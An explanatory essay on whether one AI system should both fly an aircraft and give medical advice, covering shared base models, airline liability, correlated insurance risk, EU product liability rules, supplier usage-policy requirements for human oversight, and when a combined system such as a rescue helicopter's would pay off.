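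Waymo has concentrated on driving, and specifically on taxis. In 2023 it paused most of its work on self-driving lorries, even though lorries and taxis use the same roads and need many of the same skills. The lorry business still had its own vehicles, customers and operations. But Waymo also draws on general-purpose AI. In 2024 its researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's Gemini.

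| Products | What they share | What is separate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's consumer and hospital health products | OpenAI's general GPT models | Data controls, contracts and connected tools |
| Claude and Claude for Healthcare | General model | Medical databases and privacy arrangements |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Identical parameters | Safeguards and permitted users |
| Mythos 5.1 and Claude Security | Underlying model | Task, interface and customers |
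| Tesla's cars and robots | Computer and vision technology, by Tesla's account | Bodies, controls and hazards |
| Waymo's EMMA and Google's Gemini | Base model, in research | Driving data and outputs |

None of these companies sells one product that takes responsibility for two unrelated high-stakes jobs.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

An airline may be liable for what happens to a sick passenger even if it didn't cause the illness. In *Olympic Airways v. Husain* (2004), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a passenger with asthma who died after a flight attendant refused to move him away from smokers. It ruled that her refusal could count as an "accident", which made the airline liable under an international treaty. A court might reason similarly about a cabin screen that displayed instructions to give the wrong drug.

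The airline would then try to recover its money from whoever made the system. This is simpler with a combined system, because there is one maker to pursue. With separate systems, the medical company may say that the flying system did not pass on a fact, and the flying company may say that the medical system did not request it.

A combined system is simpler for the buyer but riskier for the seller. Suppose a medical product leads to one $5 million claim every five years, and a flying product leads to one $1 billion crash every thousand years. Each costs an average of $1 million a year. A modest company can survive the medical claims, but not the crash, unless it has a lot of insurance. If it sold one product for both jobs, a crash could destroy its medical business even though the medical work was not at fault. Using separate companies or subsidiaries can limit that loss.

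Insurers also care about whether claims arrive together. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of making a $1 million claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and will hardly ever pay more than $20 million. If a single flaw would make every customer claim at once, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. It has to keep far more money in reserve, and will charge customers for that. When one system does two jobs, a flaw in it can cause claims from both in the same year. Separate products reduce this risk only if they don't share the flaw, so an insurer has good reason to ask whether they use the same base model.

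The supplier of that model may also be liable. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer and, in some circumstances, from the maker of a defective component. A supplier that sells to airlines, hospitals and power stations could face claims from all of them, so it has a reason to restrict high-stakes uses by contract.

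### What suppliers demand of high-stakes users

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* shows what such a contract can require. A qualified person must review medical advice about a particular patient, including diagnosis, urgency and dose, before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the advice and remains responsible for it, and the patient must know that AI was involved.

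The policy has other rules for equipment that acts on the model's output without human approval, and these cover both steering an aircraft and giving a drug. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Limits on quantities such as speed and dose must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that doesn't depend on the model, much like the guard Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

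These terms would make a combined system much less appealing on the invented airliner. A doctor on the ground would have to approve the advice about chest pain, and a pilot on the ground would have to be able to take over the flying. The airline would still pay for two kinds of professional, even if one AI did both jobs. Because an aircraft can't stop in the air, it would also need a conventional autopilot that could keep it safe if the link to the ground failed.

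Suppliers can also change their terms. In 2025 Anthropic's *Usage policy update* said that the requirements for high-risk uses applied only when consumers saw the model's output, not to dealings between businesses. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses the products for these purposes. An airline that had designed its system around the old terms might have had to hire reviewers.

Anthropic may limit or suspend a customer's access if it suspects a violation. If an airline used one system for everything, a dispute about medical advice could interrupt its flights. Separate contracts would limit the interruption to the disputed service, provided that the supplier didn't suspend the whole company.

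### When a buyer would pay for a combined system

Some buyers might still want a combined system. They would probably have little space or power for a second system and poor links to outside specialists. A single organisation would probably be responsible for both jobs, and each job would constantly need information from the other.

A rescue helicopter with one AI that flies the aircraft and looks after the patient would meet nearly all of these conditions, while an airliner meets few.

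| Condition | Airliner | Rescue helicopter | Ship to Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little space or power to spare | No | Yes | Yes |
| One operator for both jobs | Not if a ground service gives the advice | Usually | Yes |
| Jobs constantly share information | No, mainly when deciding whether to divert | Yes | Sometimes |
| Poor links | Sometimes | In mountains | Always |

Limited space is the weakest of these reasons on its own, because two separate products can share one base model. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes. Two such models need 200 gigabytes, but one base model with two small adapters needs about 101. The buyer can save nearly half the storage and still have separate tests and permissions for each product.

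Poor communication links, such as those on the way to Mars, are a reason to carry both skills aboard, but not to combine them in one system. They also rule out suppliers that offer their models only over the internet. Using a single operator avoids the problem of two companies with different aims, but one company can also run two separate systems.

The strongest reason to build a combined system is that the jobs constantly share information. Suppose the helicopter is carrying a patient with damaged lungs and reaches a mountain ridge. Climbing over it would lower the oxygen in his blood because the air is thinner, but going round would get him to hospital ten minutes later. The ventilator can make up for some of the altitude, but only while the oxygen supply lasts. The best route, height and ventilator setting depend on one another and change with his condition. Separate systems for flying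 and ventilation could disturb each other, as the autopilot and autothrottle did on older airliners.

Few customers need a system that combines flying and medical care. If it cost $400 million to develop and the maker could sell it for 2,000 helicopters, the maker would have to recover $200,000 per helicopter before earning anything. Spread over 20,000 airliners, the same cost would be $20,000 each. The maker could reduce the price by starting with flying and medical products it already sold separately. It would then have to develop and prove only the part that weighs the patient's oxygen against the route.
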